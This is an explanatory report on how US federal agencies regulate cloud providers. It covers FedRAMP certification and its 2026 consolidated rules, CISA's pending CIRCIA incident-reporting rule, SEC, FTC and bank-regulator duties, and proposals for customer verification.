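# Federal rules that already govern US cloud providers, and what customer verification would add

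## Why does no single agency regulate cloud providers?

Cloud providers rent out computing power, data storage and software over a network. The best known are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Banks, hospitals, government departments and AI developers all run systems on rented machines. No US federal agency is responsible for regulating cloud providers as such. A large provider instead answers to several bodies, each involved for its own legal reason: FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for the cloud services it buys; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and the Treasury and the bank regulators.

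Congress usually gives an agency power over an industry, such as banking, or over a relationship, such as the one between a company and its shareholders. Cloud computing is a technology that every industry buys, and Congress has never created a regulator for the companies that rent it out. Agencies therefore regulate a provider through its customers, contracts or investors.

### What providers rent out, and who secures it

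The usual official definition of cloud computing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes a shared pool of computing resources that customers can use over a network, on demand, with very little involvement from the provider. Many customers share the same hardware, and the provider meters what each one uses. Self-service matters for regulation because a provider can rent out large amounts of computing power without any employee dealing with the customer. Shared hardware also matters, because a fault at one provider can affect organisations in unrelated industries on the same day.

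Mell and Grance distinguish three service models. A company that runs its payroll on infrastructure as a service (IaaS) rents processing, storage and networking, then installs its own operating system and payroll program. With platform as a service (PaaS), the company supplies only the payroll program, and the provider runs the servers and operating system. With software as a service (SaaS), the company logs in to a payroll application that the provider runs entirely.

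Security work moves with the model. The industry's name for the split is shared responsibility, and NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), a guidance sheet from the National Security Agency, sets out who typically does what:

| Model | Provider secures | Customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| IaaS | Physical equipment; the separation between one customer and another | Operating system, applications, network settings, data, accounts |
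| PaaS | Hardware, operating system, networking, platform software | Its own application code, service settings, data, accounts |
| SaaS | Everything down to and including the application | Service settings, access rules, data, accounts |

Customers often assume that the provider protects more than it does, according to NSA, while the provider's automated systems carry out customers' instructions without anyone at the provider checking them. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's 2023 study, *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*, traced many security incidents to customers who had set up their services incorrectly. Because a large part of the problem lies with customers and the rest with providers, a regulator that writes rules for only one group can't address all of it. IaaS is the hardest case, since the customer controls most of the software and the provider may know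 little about what runs on its machines.

None of this vocabulary creates a legal category of business. NIST wrote its definition as guidance for federal agencies, and anyone else may ignore it. Even the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, does not define cloud computing, as Jamison (2026) reported in *GAO Flags Outdated Acquisition Rules, Conflicting Guidance*.

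### Five legal routes to a provider

The most familiar route is a sale to the government. A federal agency buying cloud services can attach conditions to the purchase, as any customer can, and FedRAMP standardizes those conditions so that one agency can reuse the security review done for another. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), an inventory by Congress's auditing arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 15 rules specific to the information technology sector. Fourteen of them are procurement rules, which bind only companies that contract with the government.

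A provider may also belong to critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. Federal policy recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology and communications, but cloud computing has no sector of its own. Membership matters because the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs CISA to collect reports of serious cyberattacks. The final rule that would implement the act went to White House review on 1 October 2026.

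The SEC can require publicly traded companies to tell investors about cybersecurity. Its 2023 rule applies to public companies in every industry, so it covers a publicly traded cloud provider the same way it covers an airline or a supermarket chain.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, including false promises about how well a company protects its customers' data. Its authority does not depend on a provider having a contract, being publicly listed or belonging to a particular sector. This makes consumer protection the broadest of the five routes and also the least specific about what a provider must do.

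Finally, the Bank Service Company Act lets the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examine certain services that an outside company, such as a cloud provider, performs for a bank, as though the bank were performing them itself. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, this power covers only the service, not the provider more generally. Financial regulators otherwise take little interest in which technology a bank chooses, but they hold the bank responsible for managing it, whether or not the bank has outsourced the work.

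Each agency thus sees only the part of a provider that its own statute covers. The U.S. Department of the Treasury concluded that even within finance, "no single agency can see across" the sector's many uses of the cloud and the dependencies between them. *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023), from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made a similar complaint about the government as a whole, arguing that oversight had lagged behind the cloud's importance to critical systems. Maia Hamin, one of its co-authors, told The Record for its article *Power lines* that government policy still assesses individual cloud products and neglects the infrastructure underneath.

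Having many regulators does not guarantee that they cover everything. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) gives the example of flaws that providers can fix without any action by customers, which providers do not comprehensively disclose. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would publish identifiers for critical flaws, but these are only a subset, and the providers decide which flaws qualify. The brief concludes that cloud-specific flaws "fall between existing institutional mandates". Its evidence concerns vulnerability disclosure, so it does not support a conclusion about every duty providers have.

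Congress could put cloud providers under a regulator of their own, as it has often done with large, concentrated, utility-like industries. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* proposes a law along those lines, which would make the cloud its own critical infrastructure sector and require providers to know who their customers are.

### A large provider and a small one

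AWS meets all five conditions. It sells to federal agencies, serves banks, does business across the economy, and operates in the information technology sector. Its parent, Amazon, is a public company, so SEC requirements apply to Amazon and cover what happens at AWS. The U.S. Department of the Treasury cites 2021 figures showing that AWS took nearly 39% of worldwide IaaS revenue, compared with 21% for Microsoft Azure and 7% for Google.

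A hypothetical privately owned company with thirty employees that rents AI chips to start-ups would have fewer duties. FedRAMP does not apply because the company has no federal contracts, the SEC's disclosure rule does not apply because it has no public shareholders, and the Bank Service Company Act does not apply because it has no bank customers. The FTC can still act if the company misleads its customers. Whether it would have to report a cyberattack to CISA depends on the tests in the final CIRCIA rule. It therefore has one set of duties, perhaps two, compared with five for the first company, even though both may run the same chips in similar buildings.

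The small company can become subject to new rules without changing its technology. If it signs a contract to process data for a bank, bank regulators can examine that service. If it sells to a federal agency, it becomes subject to FedRAMP, and if it lists on a stock market, it becomes subject to SEC rules.

There is some reason to worry about which companies end up with the fewest duties. The Atlantic Council warns that newer, AI-focused providers may lack the mature security operations of the established giants, though this is a judgement about what is likely, without a survey to support it. A failure at a small provider would normally harm far fewer people than a failure at AWS, which is a fair argument for asking less of small providers. But apart from whatever threshold the CIRCIA rule sets, the five routes don't assign duties by size, so a small provider with one federal customer can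 have heavier security duties than a much larger one with none.

### Four kinds of duty

The agencies impose four kinds of requirements. A provider may have to meet a security standard by putting protections in place and, often, proving to an assessor that it has done so. It may have to file an incident report, a confidential notice to a government body that an attack or failure has occurred. It may have to make a disclosure, a public statement to investors or consumers. Or it may have to establish who is renting the service, keep a record, and sometimes report it. This last requirement is called customer verification, or "know your customer", a phrase from banking.

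Existing law mostly requires companies to meet security standards, report incidents and make disclosures. GAO found 117 cybersecurity regulations from 37 federal agencies in force as of June 2026, and 80 of them require private companies to report to the government. Of these, 48 cover incidents, 52 cover security plans or other technical information, and 25 cover audits or assessments, with some rules counted more than once. Companies submit plans and audits mostly to show that they meet a standard. The main public disclosure requirement comes from the SEC's rule.

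Customer identification barely appears in GAO's inventory. The nearest entries are a Justice Department rule that restricts access to sensitive American data by certain foreign countries and people, and a Commerce Department scheme for approving data centres under the export controls. GAO may have missed others, because it searched the federal rulebook for terms such as "cyber" and "information technology security", which a rule requiring customer identification need not contain. The inventory also predates a Commerce rule on remote access to AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. It is good evidence that identification duties are rare in cybersecurity law, but weaker evidence about the rest of federal law. A general duty of this kind for cloud providers has been under consideration since January 2024, when the government proposed that providers investigate and report foreign clients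 developing AI on their platforms (Rozen and Hawkins, 2024, *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate*).

### What counts as fragmentation

GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) distinguishes three terms that critics of this system tend to use interchangeably. Fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one organisation within an agency, is involved in the same broad area of national need, and that the government could serve that need better. Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, engage in similar activities or target similar groups. Duplication, the narrowest term, means that two or more agencies carry out the same activities or provide the same services for the same recipients. GAO places the three on a continuum because fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication.

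Cloud regulation involves more than one agency. Most of the argument is about whether there is room for improvement, and GAO does not assume an answer either way. Several agencies may properly work on one problem when it is large or complex. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) repeats this point and adds that managing such arrangements poorly can create burden, confusion and unnecessary cost.

GAO devised these terms mainly for government programmes that deliver services, so they need slight adjustment for regulation, where the "recipient" is a company that must comply. For example, an attack on a provider might lead to a confidential report to CISA and a public statement under the SEC's rule. These duties overlap, but they serve different readers for different purposes, so abolishing either would lose something. If a contractor has to send essentially the same security plan to four agencies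 that buy the same service, that is duplication, or very close to it. GAO describes the reporting rules in its inventory as only potentially duplicative, because it matched them by type of report and did not establish that any particular company has to file the same facts twice.

Rules conflict when satisfying one means breaching another, or at least running two different versions of the same safeguard. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, testimony from June 2024, describes four federal agencies whose data security requirements for state governments had conflicting parameters, including the number of failed log-on attempts allowed. A state could presumably satisfy all four by adopting the strictest limit, so this was the milder kind of conflict.

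Cumulative burden is the total work that all the duties create. It can be heavy even if no two of them duplicate or conflict, because each has its own forms, legal work and deadlines. Several industry participants told GAO that time spent on compliance and on reports to multiple agencies left less time for responding to incidents and strengthening their systems. These companies have an interest in lighter rules, and GAO did not estimate the hours lost.

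The table below lists the main regimes and, for comparison, the proposed customer verification rule. A regime here means a set of duties that rests on one legal authority.

| Regime | Agency | Legal route | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | General Services Administration, with the agencies that buy | Sells to the government | Security standard; incident report |
| CIRCIA (rule under review) | CISA | Belongs to critical infrastructure | Incident report |
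| Cybersecurity disclosure rule | SEC | Shares trade publicly | Disclosure |
| Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | FTC | Does business with or affects consumers | Security standard, applied case by case |
| Bank Service Company Act | Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC | Serves regulated banks | Security standard, through examination; notice of disruptions to client banks |
| Customer verification (proposed) | Commerce Department | Rents IaaS to foreign customers | Identifying customers |

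## What must a provider do to sell cloud services to the government?

A provider normally needs two approvals before a federal agency can keep government data on its service. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies that the service has passed a security review. The agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After that, the provider must keep showing that the service is secure and must tell its government customers quickly when something goes wrong.

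### The law behind the programme

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires each federal agency to run a security programme for its information and systems. GAO explains that this includes information and systems that another organisation provides or manages for the agency. An agency that moves its email to a commercial cloud is still legally responsible for protecting that email, so it passes security requirements on to the provider.

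If every agency did this separately, a provider with twenty federal customers could face twenty reviews. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage technology, set up FedRAMP in December 2011 so that agencies could share a single review. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act and placed it in the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

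Under OMB's current memorandum, M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), agencies must obtain a FedRAMP authorization for any cloud service that creates, collects, processes, stores or maintains federal information on their behalf. The memo exempts search engines, social media, some systems that only one agency uses, and minor services whose compromise would pose negligible risk. An agency may require authorization as a condition of winning a contract only if enough vendors can compete or an exception to the competition rules applies. A provider can therefore sometimes win the contract first and complete the review before the service goes live.

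### From application to use

Suppose a company wants to sell a case-management application to the Department of Labor. It assembles a package of evidence about how the application protects data. An independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes checks the evidence. FedRAMP reviews the result and, if satisfied, lists the application on its public Marketplace. The department then reads the package, considers what data it plans to put in the application, and issues an authorization to operate, which is its own formal decision to use the service. It sends FedRAMP a copy of the authorization, along with any settings that might help other agencies.

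People often confuse the last two approvals. FedRAMP complains in *What's Changing in 2026* that "far too many people" thought its approval meant accepting risk on behalf of the whole government. Its approval only establishes that someone has assessed the service properly. A department that wants to store medical records may reasonably hesitate to use a service that another department uses for meeting notes.

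The order of the steps can vary. In the older arrangement, a sponsoring agency assesses the service for its own use, and FedRAMP then decides whether other agencies can rely on that assessment. Under Young's memo, FedRAMP's director can also approve a service without a sponsor if several agencies could reasonably be expected to use it. This helps new companies, which may struggle to find a sponsor before they have any federal customers. Agencies can also try a service for up to twelve months under a temporary authorization.

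The FedRAMP process keeps some sellers out. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), officials at 15 of 24 large agencies said they had trouble finding authorized services. Eleven of the 15 had been unable to buy a service, or had significantly delayed a purchase, because the vendor couldn't or wouldn't go through FedRAMP. One reason is the cost, which providers and agencies estimated for an earlier GAO review at anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*. The estimates vary so much partly because they didn't all count costs the same way.

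### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

On 25 June 2026 FedRAMP launched the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single rulebook that replaces much of a scattered collection of long guidance documents and FAQs. The official version is a machine-readable file, and the web pages are only for reference, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

FedRAMP now calls its authorizations "certifications", to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate. The 2022 Act and Young's memo still use the older word. Certifications come in four classes. Class A is a new entry level for providers that plan to move up later, while Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels. FedRAMP dropped the old labels because federal standards require each agency to set the impact level of its own system, and the providers' labels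 made it look as though that level had already been set.

The security evidence that providers submit is also changing. Providers used to write a long system security plan in Word and track weaknesses in Excel. They now supply a record of their security decisions, mostly in JSON, a structured text format that software can read and fill in from live data. FedRAMP has also withdrawn most of the specific values it set for individual safeguards, and lets providers choose and explain their own. As a result, a company with a sound commercial product will have less to rebuild for the government, but an agency comparing two services will have to look more closely at what each provider chose.

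Two types of certification exist side by side for now. Rev5, the older one, takes its name from the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls and relies heavily on written documentation. FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, measures security outcomes through a set of "Key Security Indicators" and automates as much of the checking as it can. FedRAMP intends 20x to replace Rev5, on a timetable that it sets out partly in *Important Deadlines*:

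| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | The new rules take effect; new 20x applicants must follow them |
| 7 December 2026 | Deadline for adopting the rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities |
| 1 January 2027 | The rules become mandatory for existing certifications and new Rev5 applicants, with grace periods |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 1 February 2028 | The last grace periods end; services that don't comply lose certification |
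| 31 December 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least this date |

*Time for a Change* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, is the source for the December 2026 deadline and also treats the last date as a firm end for Rev5. FedRAMP itself says "at least until" that date and allows for other instructions, so Rev5 could end earlier or later.

Nearly all certified services still have to move to 20x. In November 2026 FedRAMP listed 559 certified services, some of which may belong to the same provider, and 39 of them (about 7%) held 20x certifications. The total was 502 shortly before the new rules came out, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*, and FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wants thousands within a few years.

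Perplexity, an AI search company, offered the first Class C service to complete the full 20x process. The certification made it possible for GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its product. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, counted seven Class A certifications at the start of November, plus 12 in Class B and about 14 in Class C from the pilot phase. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process. No service had yet earned a 20x certification in Class D, the class for the most sensitive uses.

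### Keeping the certification

Certification lapses if the provider stops maintaining it. Each quarter the provider must send a report listing, among other things, the agencies that use the service directly, the vulnerabilities it has decided to accept, major changes, and any incidents it has reported. If there were no incidents, it must attest to that.

A provider must also give notice of some changes to its service. Davis Wright Tremaine describes three categories of change. A provider can make routine recurring changes, such as regular security fixes, without telling anyone. After finishing an "adaptive" change, which poses no substantial new risk, it has 10 business days to notify FedRAMP and its agency customers. A "transformative" change, which could alter an agency's view of the risk, requires notice 30 business days before work starts, again 10 business days before, and twice more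 afterwards. The old rules required 30 days' notice of any significant change. The new ones let providers update their services more often, as Young asked in her memo.

These reports help only if agencies read them. In a review published in June 2026, GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three. The Small Business Administration, for instance, had not reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for one of its two systems. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, and because GAO checked the agencies' records, it may have missed reviews they didn't document. Still, the finding suggests that a provider can meet all its duties while its customer gives its reports little attention.

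### Reporting an incident to federal customers

FedRAMP's old procedures gave providers one hour to report any incident, suspected or confirmed, that caused an actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP acknowledged in *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, a consultation paper on replacing those procedures, that it had not enforced them consistently and that most certified providers rarely notified it of an incident. It blamed the procedures' broad and unclear wording.

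FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* rules set a new, narrower trigger for reporting. A provider must report an incident only if it compromises, or probably will compromise, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. The provider does not have to report an intrusion that exposes only a commercial customer's files. It posts outages on a status page instead, which must show at least the past 30 days.

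The deadline depends on the class of the service and on a severity rating from N1 to N5. N1 means a minimal effect on customers, and N2 means a narrow effect. N3 means a disruptive effect on one agency. N4 means a debilitating effect on one agency or a disruptive effect on several, and N5 means a debilitating effect on several agencies.

| Class | First report, N3 to N5 | First report, N1 and N2 | Updates, N3 to N5 | Final report after recovery, N3 to N5 |
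|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 hours | 1 business day | Every business day | 3 business days |
| C | 1 hour | 24 hours for N2; 1 business day for N1 | Every 6 hours | 6 hours |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Every 3 hours | 3 hours |

Class A has the same deadlines as Class B, but only the final report is compulsory. If an intruder copied records belonging to two agencies from a Class C service and seriously disrupted both agencies, the incident would be rated N4. The provider would have to send a first report within an hour, an update every six hours, and a final report within six hours of recovery.

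The fifteen-minute deadline starts only after the provider has concluded that the incident is reportable and has either rated it or declined to, so it is less drastic than it looks. The rules require the provider to conclude "promptly" that an incident is reportable. A provider that skips the rating must treat the incident as N5. Since N3, N4 and N5 share the same deadlines within each class, skipping the rating makes the report due sooner only for minor incidents.

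A provider reports an incident by emailing FedRAMP, notifying each affected agency through that agency's own procedure, and posting an update on an online portal for its government customers. FedRAMP lists 14 agency authorizations for Datadog's government monitoring service, so an incident that affected every agency customer could involve up to 14 different procedures. FedRAMP encourages providers to automate reporting and has published a standard data format for the reports, but agencies still have their own procedures.

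These rules apply to existing Rev5 services from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June 2027. Existing 20x services have the same start date, but their grace period ends with the first independent assessment that begins after that date. A provider that fails to follow the procedures has three months to correct the failure before FedRAMP considers revoking its certification.

### Defence contracts and sensitive information

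Some contracts require another report. Under the Defense Department's standard clause on protecting sensitive unclassified information, contractors must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours. This duty comes from the contract, and a FedRAMP certification does not remove it.

Most other agencies may soon use something similar. In June 2026 the government proposed a rule on controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified, such as Social Security numbers or details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Contractors would have 72 hours from discovery to report unauthorized access, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). The drafters chose that deadline to match CISA's forthcoming rule under CIRCIA. Contractors would also have to meet NIST security standards, and contractors that fell short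 could face penalties under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

An earlier draft, from January 2025, allowed only eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. Industry groups still object to the new version. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days, citing difficulty and cost. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the longer period but pointed out that reports would still go to a separate contact at each agency rather than to a central hub. The Chamber's point bears more directly on fragmentation, because a shared deadline does little to reduce the number of reports.

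Procurement lawyers told Starks that the rule could become final by the end of 2026, and probably will before President Trump's term ends. The earlier date may be optimistic, because a separate October 2023 proposal on cybersecurity requirements for unclassified federal information systems was still unfinished in May 2026, according to GAO.

### Do agencies accept each other's reviews?

FedRAMP saves work only if the second agency to buy a service relies on the review done for the first. Congress made that reliance the default. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate" when an agency decides whether to authorize the service. Under Young's memo, the presumption holds only at or below the security level that FedRAMP reviewed, and only while the provider keeps the approval current.

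An agency can depart from the presumption if its head finds a "demonstrable need" for extra security requirements, or if the agency finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient", in which case it must record its reasons. The presumption also leaves each agency's FISMA responsibilities intact. That is sensible, since the agency answers for the data, but it gives a cautious official a reason to ask for more. To limit such requests, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) bars agencies from demanding additional material from a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate determines that there is a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP.

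Agencies had reused reviews hundreds of times across more than 300 services by July 2024, according to Young. Their use of FedRAMP rose 60% between 2019 and 2023, though GAO found that some departments were still buying cloud services outside the process (ExecutiveGov, 2024). Reuse varies greatly by service. Datadog's 14 authorizations include 13 reuses, while several other services on the Marketplace show none, though some of these may be new. FedRAMP said in November 2026 that agencies were widely using the 20x pilot services but that it lacked the data to show this.

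The Defense Department accepts other agencies' reviews only for less sensitive data. It uses its own scale of impact levels and, according to its list on the DoD Cyber Exchange, accepts FedRAMP's moderate approval at level 2. Services at higher levels are listed with separate provisional authorizations from the department. A provider that wants to host more sensitive military data therefore has the extra work of a further approval, which the data may justify.

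None of these figures measures how often an agency asks a certified provider for more than the package contains, which is the best test of the presumption. The requirement to notify FedRAMP of such demands could eventually provide that number. For now, it's fair to conclude that agencies reuse each other's reviews, but that the amount of remaining duplicate work is unknown. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, warned in July 2026 that progress could stall if agencies lacked incentives to take part, MeriTalk reported.

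Walkinshaw was speaking about renewing the 2022 Act, which repeals its own FedRAMP provisions, including the presumption, on 23 December 2027, five years after enactment. MeriTalk gives the expiry as the end of fiscal year 2027, almost three months earlier, but the statute's text supports the December date. OMB ran FedRAMP for eleven years without a statute and could presumably do so again, but agencies would no longer be legally required to presume that a review is adequate. FedRAMP's timetable for retiring Rev5 runs a year past the expiry.

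### What certification leaves out

A cloud service needs FedRAMP certification to be sold to the government. A service that breaks the 2026 rules loses its certification, with public notice, and can regain it by complying. FedRAMP says it will take no other punitive action. A provider that decides federal business isn't worth the cost can leave the programme and keep serving other customers.

The review covers how well the provider's systems protect federal data. This includes how the provider checks that a user may log in to an agency's account, but not who rents other machines in the same data centre. The quarterly report names the agencies that use a service but does not have to name the provider's commercial customers. Congress addressed foreign influence in the 2022 Act by providing for assessors to declare foreign interests and suggesting that OMB's annual reports cover foreign ownership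 of providers, but neither provision covers the people who rent the service.

Judging by names such as "Datadog for Government", many certified services are separate government versions. In the memo, Young discourages this and asks agencies to generally use the same infrastructure as a provider's commercial customers, so that they get new features and security improvements sooner. As agencies do so, more federal data will sit on hardware that the provider also rents to the public. FedRAMP does not require the provider to establish who those other customers are.

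## When must a provider report a cyberattack to CISA?

Private cloud providers do not yet have to report cyberattacks to CISA. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) states that only federal civilian agencies must report, while everyone else may do so voluntarily. Once CISA's final rule under CIRCIA takes effect, the organisations it applies to, called covered entities, will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

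The final rule was still under White House review on 10 November 2026, and its text had not been released. The statute already sets the main deadlines and the legal protections for reports, but the final rule will determine who must report and which incidents they must report. The best guide to those requirements is the proposal CISA published on 4 April 2024.

### What Congress decided and what it left to CISA

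CIRCIA became law on 15 March 2022. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), cites two earlier attacks as major reasons for the law. In one, attackers hid malicious code in legitimate updates to a SolarWinds product. In the other, attackers compromised Kaseya, which provided IT services to other businesses. Each attack reached many organisations through one supplier, and an attack on a cloud provider could spread the same way.

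Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the 72 hours start when a covered entity "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, so time a provider spends working out whether a strange log-in was an intrusion may not count. CISA cannot require the report sooner. A covered entity that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too minor to report on its own. If it pays before the 72 hours are up, it may cover both the incident and the payment in one report.

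After the first report, the company must promptly send a supplemental report whenever it learns something substantially new or pays a ransom. This duty lasts until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

Much of the rest depends on definitions that Congress told CISA to write:

| Subject | Fixed by statute | Left to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Only organisations in a critical infrastructure sector | Which of those organisations count as covered entities |
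| Which incidents | Actual harm of at least one listed type; a near miss does not count | The exact threshold |
| Ransom payments | Any money or other asset delivered as ransom, including virtual currency | Nothing of substance |
| Deadlines | 72 hours and 24 hours | Timing of supplemental reports; the date the duties begin |
| Contents of a report | A minimum list | The full list and the form |
| Records | A duty to preserve relevant data | Which data, and for how long |

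CISA proposed that companies keep logs, samples of malicious software, messages exchanged with the attacker, forensic reports and similar material for at least two years after their last required report. They would not have to create records they did not already have.

### Which cloud providers the proposal would cover

The proposed rule defines a cloud provider as any organisation offering products or services related to cloud computing, as NIST defines it. This would make Mell and Grance's NIST definition, which is only guidance, part of a binding regulation. But the term "cloud provider" appears in the part of the rule about incidents, not in the tests for who must report.

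An organisation in a critical infrastructure sector would have to report if it met either a size test or a sector test. It would meet the size test by exceeding the Small Business Administration's limit for a small business in its industry. AWS, Microsoft and Google would all easily exceed that limit.

The sector tests apply regardless of company size. Two of the four tests for information technology matter most to cloud providers. One covers any company that knowingly provides or supports IT products or services for the federal government. Every FedRAMP-certified provider with an agency customer would therefore have to report to CISA, in addition to reporting to its federal customers under FedRAMP's rules.

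The other covers companies that developed certain sensitive software and still sell, license or maintain it. This includes software that runs with elevated privileges, controls access to data, or has direct access to computing or networking resources, as well as software that directly depends on such components. Cloud providers commonly use such software to divide a physical machine among several customers, so a provider that wrote and maintains its own would probably meet the test.

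The proposal would not cover the hypothetical thirty-employee company that rents AI chips to start-ups if the company is below the size limit, has no federal customers and runs only software written by others. A single federal contract would bring it under the proposal, and writing its own program to allocate chips among customers probably would too. Its engineers might write such a program without anyone at the company realising that it had legal consequences.

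### Which incidents would count

Under the proposal, a covered entity must report an incident that leads to any one of these outcomes:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorized access to its systems or non-public information through a compromise of a cloud provider, another company that hosts or manages its systems, or its supply chain.

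A provider that was itself attacked would usually report because of lost confidentiality or disrupted service. CISA's examples include a large data theft, an intruder with lasting access, and a flood of malicious traffic that keeps customers out for an extended period. Blocked phishing emails and a public website that goes down for a few minutes normally wouldn't count. An outage caused by a faulty update probably wouldn't either, however many customers it affected, because a cyber incident must by definition occur "without lawful authority".

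The outcome involving cloud providers mainly concerns their customers, and its threshold is lower because it omits words such as "substantial" and "serious." CISA interprets the omission as deliberate, reasoning that an attack through a shared supplier can harm the country even when each customer suffers little. A hospital would have to report an intruder who reached its files through a flaw in its cloud service, even if the intruder saw only a few of them.

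The same hospital would not have to report under this heading if the intruder got in through a flaw in the hospital's own code or access controls. It would report only if the harm met one of the other tests. This could exclude a lot of cloud incidents, since the Treasury traced many of them to customers' mistakes in setting up their services. A customer may also need to know whose fault the intrusion was before it knows whether to report, and the provider may have most of the evidence. CISA acknowledges that victims sometimes won't be certain of the cause in the first few days.

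The final rule could set a higher threshold. Under the statute, CISA must require "at a minimum" one of the listed harms, which seems to allow it to require more, for example that the intruder took data.

Criminals commonly rent cloud servers under false names and use them to attack others, and the provider would usually not report these attacks. If a criminal breaks into a hospital this way, the hospital has suffered an incident, but the provider's own systems have worked normally. The hospital's report would have to include any identifying information it had about the attacker, but CIRCIA would not require the provider to find out who had rented the servers.

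### One intrusion, many reports

Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in a large provider's storage service and copies files belonging to four customers. The proposal would treat the five organisations as follows:

| Organisation | Covered? | Report to CISA? |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider | Yes, by size | Yes, if its own loss of confidentiality is substantial |
| A hospital with 200 beds | Yes; the test is 100 beds | Yes |
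| A national bank | Yes, because the OCC regulates it | Yes |
| A city of 80,000 people | Yes; the test is 50,000 people | Yes, though CISA could not enforce the duty |
| A design studio with ten employees | No | No |

CISA would receive four reports about one flaw. If the intruder had reached a thousand covered customers, CISA could receive 1,001 reports, followed by supplemental reports as each organisation learned more. Any customer that paid a ransom would have to report the payment too.

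The reports would also arrive at different times, because each organisation's 72 hours start when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A customer may not know about an incident until the provider tells it. CIRCIA does not require the provider to do so, though their contract or other laws may. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), by three lawyers at Covington & Burling, advises companies to rewrite their contracts so that suppliers must notify them promptly.

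A customer could authorize the provider to file on its behalf. This might save much work after a large intrusion, but the customer would remain responsible for the report. CIRCIA also does not loosen the Stored Communications Act, which would still limit what the provider may disclose about the communications it holds for customers.

Some of this repetition is useful because the customers' reports would show which hospitals, banks and cities the intruder had reached, while the provider's report would describe the flaw. CISA says it needs to know how widely an attack through a supplier has spread. A thousand descriptions of the same flaw would be much less useful, especially since most customers would have to get their description from the provider.

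CISA estimated that the proposal would cover 316,244 entities, which would file 210,525 reports from 2023 to 2033, or about two for every three entities. The total cost over the same period would be $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. The largest cost to industry would be reading and understanding the rule, followed by preserving records and then reporting itself.

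CISA estimated that a covered entity with one reportable incident would face an average cost of $4,139.60. This average covers organisations as different as school districts and banks, so it is a poor guide to what a complicated intrusion would cost a large cloud provider. All of these figures assume the proposed scope and would fall if the final rule covered fewer organisations.

### How the law protects reports

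Companies often hesitate to report attacks to the government because they fear fines, lawsuits or bad publicity. CIRCIA has provisions meant to reduce each of these risks.

Under the U.S. Code, federal, state, local and tribal governments may not regulate or penalize a company based on information they obtained solely through its report to CISA. This restriction does not apply to an agency that lets companies meet its reporting requirement by reporting to CISA. Regulators may also use the reports to help write general cybersecurity rules.

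The word "solely" limits this protection considerably. If a provider also describes the attack in a statement to investors or a letter to customers, a regulator can act on that. A large provider with several reporting duties will often have given the same facts to someone else.

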